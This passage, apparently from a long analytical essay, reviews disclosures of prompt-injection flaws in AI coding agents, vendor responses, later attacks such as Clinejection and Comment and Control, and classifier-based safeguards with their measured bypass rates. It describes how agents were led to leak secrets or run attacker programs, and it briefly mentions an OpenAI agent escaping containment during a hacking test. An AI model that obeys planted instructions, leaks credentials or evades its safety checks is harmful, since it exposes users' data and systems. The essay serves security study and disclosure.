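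In both projects, a public complaint got a response within a day or so after private reports had met weeks of silence, which suggests that the maintainers watched their ordinary tickets more closely than their security reports. In both cases the attention faded without a fix. A private reporting channel is of little use if nobody is responsible for reading it, and researchers who use it may wrongly assume that the vendor knows about the flaw.

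However, most of the open reports can't have gone unread. According to Embrace the Red, Cognition acknowledged the Devin reports within days but didn't answer later questions about a fix. Windsurf also acknowledged the MCP report within days and then stopped responding. Google had accepted the hidden-text problem behind one of the Jules posts as a valid bug in February 2024. That Jules post and the Devin and Windsurf posts make up eight of the 12 posts with open flaws.

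AWS had no bug bounty and a confusing contact route, yet it fixed two Amazon Q flaws in 13 and 34 days, so the lack of a bounty doesn't explain much either. The contact process delayed Rehberger by some days at the start, but the right team acted on the reports once it had them.

Willison's explanation is that fixes would have reduced the agents' usefulness too much. It fits Devin's open internet access and OpenHands' freedom to run commands, because restricting either would have meant redesigning the product.

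Most of the other open flaws, including the image leaks, were easier to fix. OpenAI could have removed two domains from ChatGPT's trusted list, and Google could have filtered hidden characters in Jules, much as Amp did after Rehberger's report, according to Embrace The Red. Windsurf could have added an optional approval setting for MCP tools. Low priority or a shortage of security staff seem more likely reasons for leaving these flaws open than concern that fixes would make the products less useful.

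Responsibility was also divided in some cases. Google's model team could leave application developers to deal with hidden text, while the Jules team could wait for the model to change. Rehberger had reported the problem at both the model and application levels, but Google had still not fixed it by August 15.

### What vendors said after publication

All Hands AI replied on August 9, the day Rehberger published his first post on OpenHands. He had also sent an email outside the usual channel the day before, so he could not tell whether the post or the email had prompted the reply. Within days, the company publicly defended its design.

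Windsurf's chief executive contacted Johann Rehberger after the first Windsurf posts appeared. According to Embrace the Red, the company was by then working on fixes for the issues he had reported nearly three months earlier.

Windsurf's handling of reports did not clearly improve afterwards. On October 12, 2025, the security company OX Security wrote to Windsurf and Cursor about known flaws in the outdated browser software inside their editors. Cursor replied, but Windsurf had not replied when OX Security published. This was a different kind of problem, and one unanswered message is weak evidence, but the lack of response resembles what Rehberger had experienced.

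Google asked to see Rehberger's drafts on Jules about a week before he published them. He sent them, but had not heard back about the status of the flaw when his post on hidden text appeared. Embrace the Red notes that Google had meanwhile moved Jules from beta to general availability with the flaw still in place.

Google was more open about the flaws in Antigravity that November. Rehberger had reported several of them to Windsurf in May, before Google licensed the code. After researchers began reporting them again, Google published a list of known issues and said it was working on fixes. On his blog, Embrace The Red, Rehberger guesses that the product's release had surprised Google's security team. A public list warns users who read it, but attackers can also learn from it which flaws still work, so it is a poor substitute for quick fixes.

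Cognition had sent Rehberger only the acknowledgement when his three Devin posts appeared. Embrace the Red records "multiple follow-up queries" that went unanswered. Cline closed the public ticket, and Rehberger reports no later response from that project.

### Publishing flaws that vendors had not fixed

Rehberger knew that attackers could also read the 12 posts about unfixed flaws. He published them to put pressure on vendors and to help users protect themselves.

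He removed the core of the planted text from the Cline post because the flaw was still open, and he left the planted text out of the ChatGPT post entirely, promising to publish it after a fix. But his posts on OpenHands and Jules show working planted text for flaws that were also open, and so does his post on Codex, where OpenAI had declined to act.

The redaction probably slowed down only inexperienced attackers. The Cline post still explains how the leak worked, and people had been publishing similar image attacks since 2023, so someone who knew those attacks could write a new version. But withholding the text does prevent simple copying, and published text spreads fast. Willison's summary reprinted the OpenHands text six days after Rehberger's post.

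Publication helped users more when they could do something about the flaw. Windsurf users could switch off dangerous MCP tools, and Devin users could remove secrets from its machine. Cline users could require approval before the agent read files, but this protected them only partly. ChatGPT users could not edit the list of trusted domains. Embrace The Red had asked OpenAI to publish that list and let business customers manage it.

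#### The argument over 90 days

A fixed deadline keeps a vendor from postponing publication indefinitely. Without one, Rehberger would have had no obvious point at which to stop waiting for Cognition, which never refused to fix the flaws but never said when it would. The campaign also suggests that publicity gets vendors' attention. All Hands AI and Windsurf's chief executive both got in touch around the time he published, after months without a substantive reply, and AWS issued its bulletin after the posts. But the table lists no later fix for Windsurf or for the OpenHands image leak.

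Secrecy also protects users less than it might seem. Several people independently found the Copilot flaw within a short time, and Rehberger used Claude to help pick out the dangerous commands in Claude Code's list. An attacker with similar tools could find the same flaws before the vendor's 90 days ran out. Embrace the Red cited attackers' use of AI in demanding faster fixes.

The strongest argument against a fixed limit is that publication adds risk for users who never read security blogs, without protecting them. Cline advertised more than two million downloads, and most of those developers probably did not change their settings because of a post on August 27. A limit of 90 days may also be too short for a redesign such as Devin's network controls, and it can push a vendor towards a narrow patch that leaves the underlying weakness in place. A small open-source project may not have the staff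 to meet the deadline.

Rehberger applied the 90-day limit flexibly, usually in the vendor's favour. He waited almost five months before publishing on OpenHands and more than nine before publishing on ChatGPT. He published the Cline flaw and Windsurf's MCP problem on the 90th day. His Jules post on hidden text came only 81 days after he reported that product, but Google had known about the cause in its models for nearly 18 months. For AI products, it is unclear whether the limit should run from when the vendor learns of a weakness in the product or in the underlying model, because one weakness in a model can reappear in every application built on it.

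For flaws with a simple repair, even 90 days looks generous. Every dated fix in the table would have met a 45-day limit, though Microsoft's would have had only a day to spare. A shorter limit for leaks through images or missing approval prompts, with extensions only for vendors that explain why they need a redesign, would suit these products better than a single limit for all flaws.

The AWS case also raises the question of how long a researcher should wait after a fix before publishing. A short delay gives people time to update. But Rehberger worked out what AWS had done to the find command by reading its code changes, and an attacker could have done the same from July 17 onwards. During the weeks in which AWS asked him to stay silent, ordinary customers were not told that they needed to update.

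## How ready the industry was, and what happened in the following year

The companies in the Month of AI Bugs compete and build their products separately, yet many of the products had the same flaws. Copilot, Amp and Kiro let the agent edit its own permissions, Claude Code and Amazon Q ran network lookups without asking, and at least six products had chat windows that loaded images from a stranger's server. The overlap may be a coincidence, or the industry may have settled on a way of building agents that produces such flaws almost everywhere, in which case fixing them one at a time would not be enough. The following year is a fair test of these explanations because other researchers examined products and features that Rehberger had not.

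### What Rehberger and Willison concluded

In his February 2026 paper on the campaign, Rehberger blames three failures that recur across the products. Vendors relied on the model's output as a security control, isolated their agents poorly, and in some cases left out human approval altogether. Relying on the model is the most basic failure, and he recommends putting the security checks after the model, in ordinary code.

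He also offers an explanation for why capable companies kept building agents this way. Embrace The Red's December 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process in which breaking a rule gradually becomes normal. The essay applies the term to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Data had shown erosion in the shuttle's rockets in cold weather, but the people in charge kept explaining it away because earlier flights had succeeded.

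In an AI company, the process might start when a team skips a check to ship a feature sooner. If nothing bad happens, the shortcut becomes the standard that the next team starts from. Rehberger thinks competition speeds this up, and that companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

Some of Rehberger's evidence comes from vendors' warnings. Chatbots came with a warning that their answers might be wrong, but three years after ChatGPT's release, vendors were warning that agents might compromise the user's computer. When Rehberger reported in 2024 that a web page could make Claude Computer Use run malware, Anthropic closed the report because its disclaimer already mentioned the risk, according to his slides. Before Google published its list of known issues, it told another researcher that an image leak in Antigravity was intended behaviour, according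 to Willison.

Willison is more pessimistic about the products themselves. In September 2022 he wrote that some systems perhaps should not exist until somebody finds a robust solution to prompt injection. Three years later, in his review of the first half of the campaign, he wrote, "It looks like we built them anyway!" and called some of the products insecure as designed.

According to Rehberger, vendors could have built much the same agents with better checks, whereas Willison thinks some agents are useful only in a form that nobody knows how to secure.

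### Reasons for doubt

Several vendors fixed their flaws within weeks, which suggests they still cared about the risk. But a vendor can fix one command quickly and still have a bad general design, as the second round of fixes to Amazon Q's command list showed.

Rehberger demonstrated the attacks on machines he controlled, so a vendor with a small security team could reasonably have dealt first with attacks already under way. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short comment on Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) wonders whether anyone will care without a high-profile case of real economic harm.

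OpenHands had argued that developers accept a similar risk whenever they install a stranger's software package. That comparison works only if agents give attackers no new way in.

Finally, Rehberger alone chose the targets, and he published only the failures. Other people's findings could answer this objection, but more of his own posts could not.

### Clinejection

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to their GitHub project to sort incoming issues. The agent was Claude Code, running in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. The researcher adnanthekhan explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the issue's title went straight into the model's prompt. The agent could also run shell commands, which are hardly needed for sorting issues.

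The researcher, adnanthekhan, tested only the first step of the attack and inferred the rest from Cline's public configuration. In the test, which used a copy of the project, Claude ran the planted program in every attempt. An intruder could then have tampered with stored files that a nightly release job reused, and taken the keys the job used to publish test versions. Those keys could also publish finished versions, so a single GitHub issue could have led to a malicious update for every Cline user.

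Someone other than adnanthekhan seems to have tampered with Cline's nightly job. The job failed in an unusual way between January 31 and February 3, 2026, and left traces typical of a tool that adnanthekhan had published for this kind of tampering. After the write-up appeared on February 9, Cline removed the agent and replaced its keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On February 17, an unknown person used the key that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed the AI agent OpenClaw. About eight hours later, Cline released a clean version and marked the bad one as deprecated.

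An attacker used an exposed key to publish an unauthorized release, but nobody has proved that the attacker got the key through prompt injection. adnanthekhan considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but this is a presumption. The damage was far smaller than it could have been because OpenClaw is not malware, the rest of the program was unchanged, and the release did not involve the editor extension, which had about five million installs.

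Users who installed that release got a bad package, the risk OpenHands had compared agents to. But if the presumed route is right, the attacker only had to open an issue to reach the release system. Previously, adnanthekhan points out, attackers had to contribute code, take over a maintainer's account or exploit a badly configured build to reach a system like this one.

### Three vendors' agents on GitHub

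In April 2026 Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub had much the same design as Cline's. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the attack, which the researchers named Comment and Control. All three agents read titles or comments that outsiders could write, and had powerful tools and secret keys in the same environment. The researchers got each agent to reveal credentials through GitHub itself, for example in a log, so blocking unknown websites would not have stopped the leaks.

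Not every project was exposed. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets when a stranger proposes a change from their own copy of a project. But most AI agents that need secrets use a different trigger that supplies them. Copilot also started work only after someone assigned it the planted issue.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid the researchers. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337. None of the flaws received a CVE, according to SecurityV0 (2026). The repairs were narrow. Google added warnings to the system prompt, and Anthropic, which had rated its flaw critical, removed one command. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still had the same tools as before and that Anthropic's had more than a security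 review needs, though he had not tried to defeat Anthropic's fix completely. Rehberger's paper criticizes repairs like Google's, which work only if the model obeys the warning.

Microsoft found another gap in Anthropic's GitHub agent and reported it on April 29. Anthropic ran shell commands in a sandbox that held no secrets, but the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still reach a key. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on May 5.

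Microsoft's researchers had begun this work after seeing outsiders plant instructions in public projects that used AI agents from several vendors. In one case, an agent followed the instructions and added a malicious script to a documentation page. Microsoft believes the attacker was practising on a copy of the real project, and someone would still have needed to merge the change. But by the spring of 2026, people other than researchers were trying these attacks.

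### The vendors' own default settings

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI. Meged tested each agent in its vendor's own repository, with the default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore couldn't blame a customer's configuration.

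In each product, one component marked something as safe, and a later component relied on that label to do something more dangerous. Meged found three such flaws in Claude Code's GitHub agent, finding each new one after Anthropic had patched the last.

| Agent | What the product treated as safe | What went wrong | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A command that had passed 23 checks | One of its options could start a program | Removed shell access |
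| Claude Code | Commands that only read | They could be used to leak secrets | Released another patch |
| Claude Code | Any page on huggingface.co | Public download counts could carry data out | Fixed the leak in version 2.1.163 |
| Gemini CLI | Commands run without access to secrets | They could read the secrets from the program that started them | Redesigned its trust rules for unattended runs |
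| Codex | A file of standing instructions | An earlier, less privileged stage could write to it | Split the work into isolated jobs |

Most of these mistakes had already appeared in the campaign. Amazon Q had also overlooked an option that starts another program, and Copilot had also loaded a trusted file that its own agent could change. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10. OpenAI now documents the Codex instructions file as untrusted input, but companies that run Codex in several stages in the same folder may still be exposed.

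Hugging Face is a site where anyone can publish AI models. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), which describes the Hugging Face leak, Claude Code's web tool could open any page there without the user's approval, including pages in an attacker's own project. Each visit to certain files counted as a download, so an attacker could read data from the pattern of downloads. ChatGPT and Codex had the same flaw with Microsoft's cloud domains. Anthropic fixed the leak more than nine months after Rehberger published those two cases.

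MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) listed no known exploitation when the record appeared in June. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives the flaw a medium score of 6.0. The record covers only the leak, not the code execution that Meged had achieved earlier, so a company that judged the research by this score would underestimate it.

The pattern also appears in the toolkits developers use to build their own agents. At the same conference, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented eleven flaws in six of these toolkits, including LangChain, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's ADK. In *Black Hat 2026*, Daniel Vaughan (2026) summarizes them as arguing that the fault lies in the framework around the model.

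### How the two explanations fared

Four groups besides Check Point studied coding agents after the campaign, chose their own targets, and found agents that combined untrusted text with access to secrets and a way to send them out. This largely answers the objection that the pattern reflected one researcher's choices. These groups also looked at well-known products and published what they broke, so their results don't show what share of agents is insecure. But agents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and GitHub all failed in similar ways, which a shared design habit explains much better than coincidence.

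Willison's stronger claim holds for fewer products. Cline's agent could have sorted issues without a shell, and adnanthekhan recommended limiting it to reading files and making the necessary GitHub requests. OpenAI could separate the stages of its workflow and keep using Codex. Microsoft advises companies to follow the Agents Rule of Two, which allows a workflow at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Many automated jobs can meet that rule without much loss.

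A general-purpose coding agent has more trouble meeting it. A developer who wants an agent to read documentation on the web, install packages and test code against a real service is asking for all three. "Insecure as designed" still seems a fair description of such agents, and GitHub came close to conceding this with its phrase "known architectural limitation".

No large-scale harm had followed by the summer of 2026. Willison had predicted a "challenger disaster" for coding agents that year and wrote on August 8 that he would love to be wrong. Fowler (2026) wrote in *Fragments* on August 4 that no big disaster had occurred despite the warning signs. He was responding to an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face. That incident arose from a test of the models' hacking abilities, so it was a failure of containment and provides little evidence about prompt injection.

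### What changed in the products

#### Sandboxes

Some vendors now turn on a sandbox by default. Vaughan describes Codex's command-line version as "sandbox-first" and argues that this protects it from the worst flaws Check Point found. Anthropic's GitHub agent automatically withholds secrets from shell commands when outsiders can start it, though its file-reading tool could still access a key until May 2026.

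Sandboxing by default was far from universal. In August 2026, Willison endorsed Rehberger's advice that users put unattended agents in a sandbox themselves, which would be unnecessary if every agent came with one (*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026).

OpenAI made its strictest protection optional. Lockdown Mode, which became available in ChatGPT in June 2026, limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. Its rules are fixed, so planted text cannot override them. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was not meant for everyone because it removes some functionality. Willison welcomed it but concluded that ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

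#### Classifiers in place of approval prompts

The largest change for ordinary users is that an automated check now makes many of the decisions they used to make. Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic unchains Claude Code with auto mode* (2026) reported. In this mode, a program called a classifier examines the agent's tool calls and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps.

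Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the new default with a study of 1,053 paid testers. Each tester saw an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but that probably can't explain a gap this wide.

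This finding weakens Rehberger's claim that missing human approval is one of the main design failures, because routine approval is a poor safeguard. But people do seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, which fits his narrower argument for prompts before consequential actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown and only 3% of individual permission requests, although many of the rejected plans were presumably just bad.

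Anthropic's figures also contain the clearest measurement of normalization of deviance, though they measure it among users. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule pre-approving shell commands, and many of those rules allowed practically anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

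Auto mode could be another step in this drift, because it removes the user from most decisions. But it adds a check for users who had already stopped reading the prompts or turned them off. Willison accepts that it is better than constant prompts but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed. Anthropic writes that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

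#### Settings files

VS Code and Kiro now ask before an agent changes certain settings files. When Anthropic's auto mode starts, it ignores user-written rules broad enough to let any program run, because commands covered by such a rule would never reach the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of these rules will inevitably be incomplete.

File editing was still a weak point in an outside test from April 2026. *Measuring the Permission Gate* gave auto mode tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions across 128 such scenarios, compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the classifier because they were file edits. The test used deliberately difficult cases and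 no planted text, and Anthropic had strengthened the classifier by August, so the 81% does not describe ordinary use of the current version.

### How often attacks still succeed

The most useful recent measurements come from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. It ran each of 72 scenarios containing planted text ten times, and counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data.

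| Agent and models | Automated check | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | None | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.03% |

Claude's models resisted almost every attack before auto mode was added, so this test can't show how much the classifier contributes. For Codex, the automated check cut the attacks' success rate by about 70%. Training has evidently made some models much harder to hijack than Rehberger's posts suggest, and the difference between vendors is large.

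The figures have other limits besides their source of funding. The attacks were written in advance and optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than adjusted to the products under test. The test used Trajectory's own browser tools, so it left out protections in the vendors' versions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

In August 2026 Rehberger got auto mode to run an attacker's program in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he said Anthropic replied that the mode was working as designed and was a convenience feature without a security guarantee. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. The result therefore doesn't contradict Trajectory's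 zero, since a model that ignores hostile instructions can still be harmed by a hostile set of files.

### What the campaign can take credit for

Some repairs clearly trace back to Rehberger's reports, including the changes to Claude Code's lookup commands, Cursor's diagrams and Amp's settings. AWS mentioned the campaign by name in its October 2025 bulletin. According to his slides, by December 2025 ChatGPT no longer loaded images from windows.net, the trusted domain in his first post.

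The fixes to Copilot and Anthropic's Filesystem server would probably have arrived without him, because other researchers had reported the same flaws.

The broader changes of 2026 are harder to attribute to the campaign. Anthropic says it introduced auto mode because approval prompts were failing and customers wanted to leave agents running for hours, and both reasons would have existed without the campaign. The cloud version of Codex already had internet access off by default when Rehberger tested it, and he presents it in his slides as an example for other vendors. Google and OpenAI changed their GitHub workflows in response to Novee. The campaign may have made vendors more receptive to reports like Novee's, but none of them has said so.

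The term "normalization of deviance" gave people a way to talk about the problem. Fowler and Willison both took it up from Rehberger, and Willison also borrowed the Challenger comparison when he predicted a disaster.

The campaign did less to stop vendors from ignoring reports, which was one of Embrace the Red's goals. Cline did not answer Rehberger's report until he published in August 2025. On January 1, 2026, adnanthekhan sent Cline a private report about its issue-sorting agent, then tried three more times to reach the company, but received only an automatic ticket number. Cline acted on February 9, the day the details became public, and later called its own response time unacceptable.
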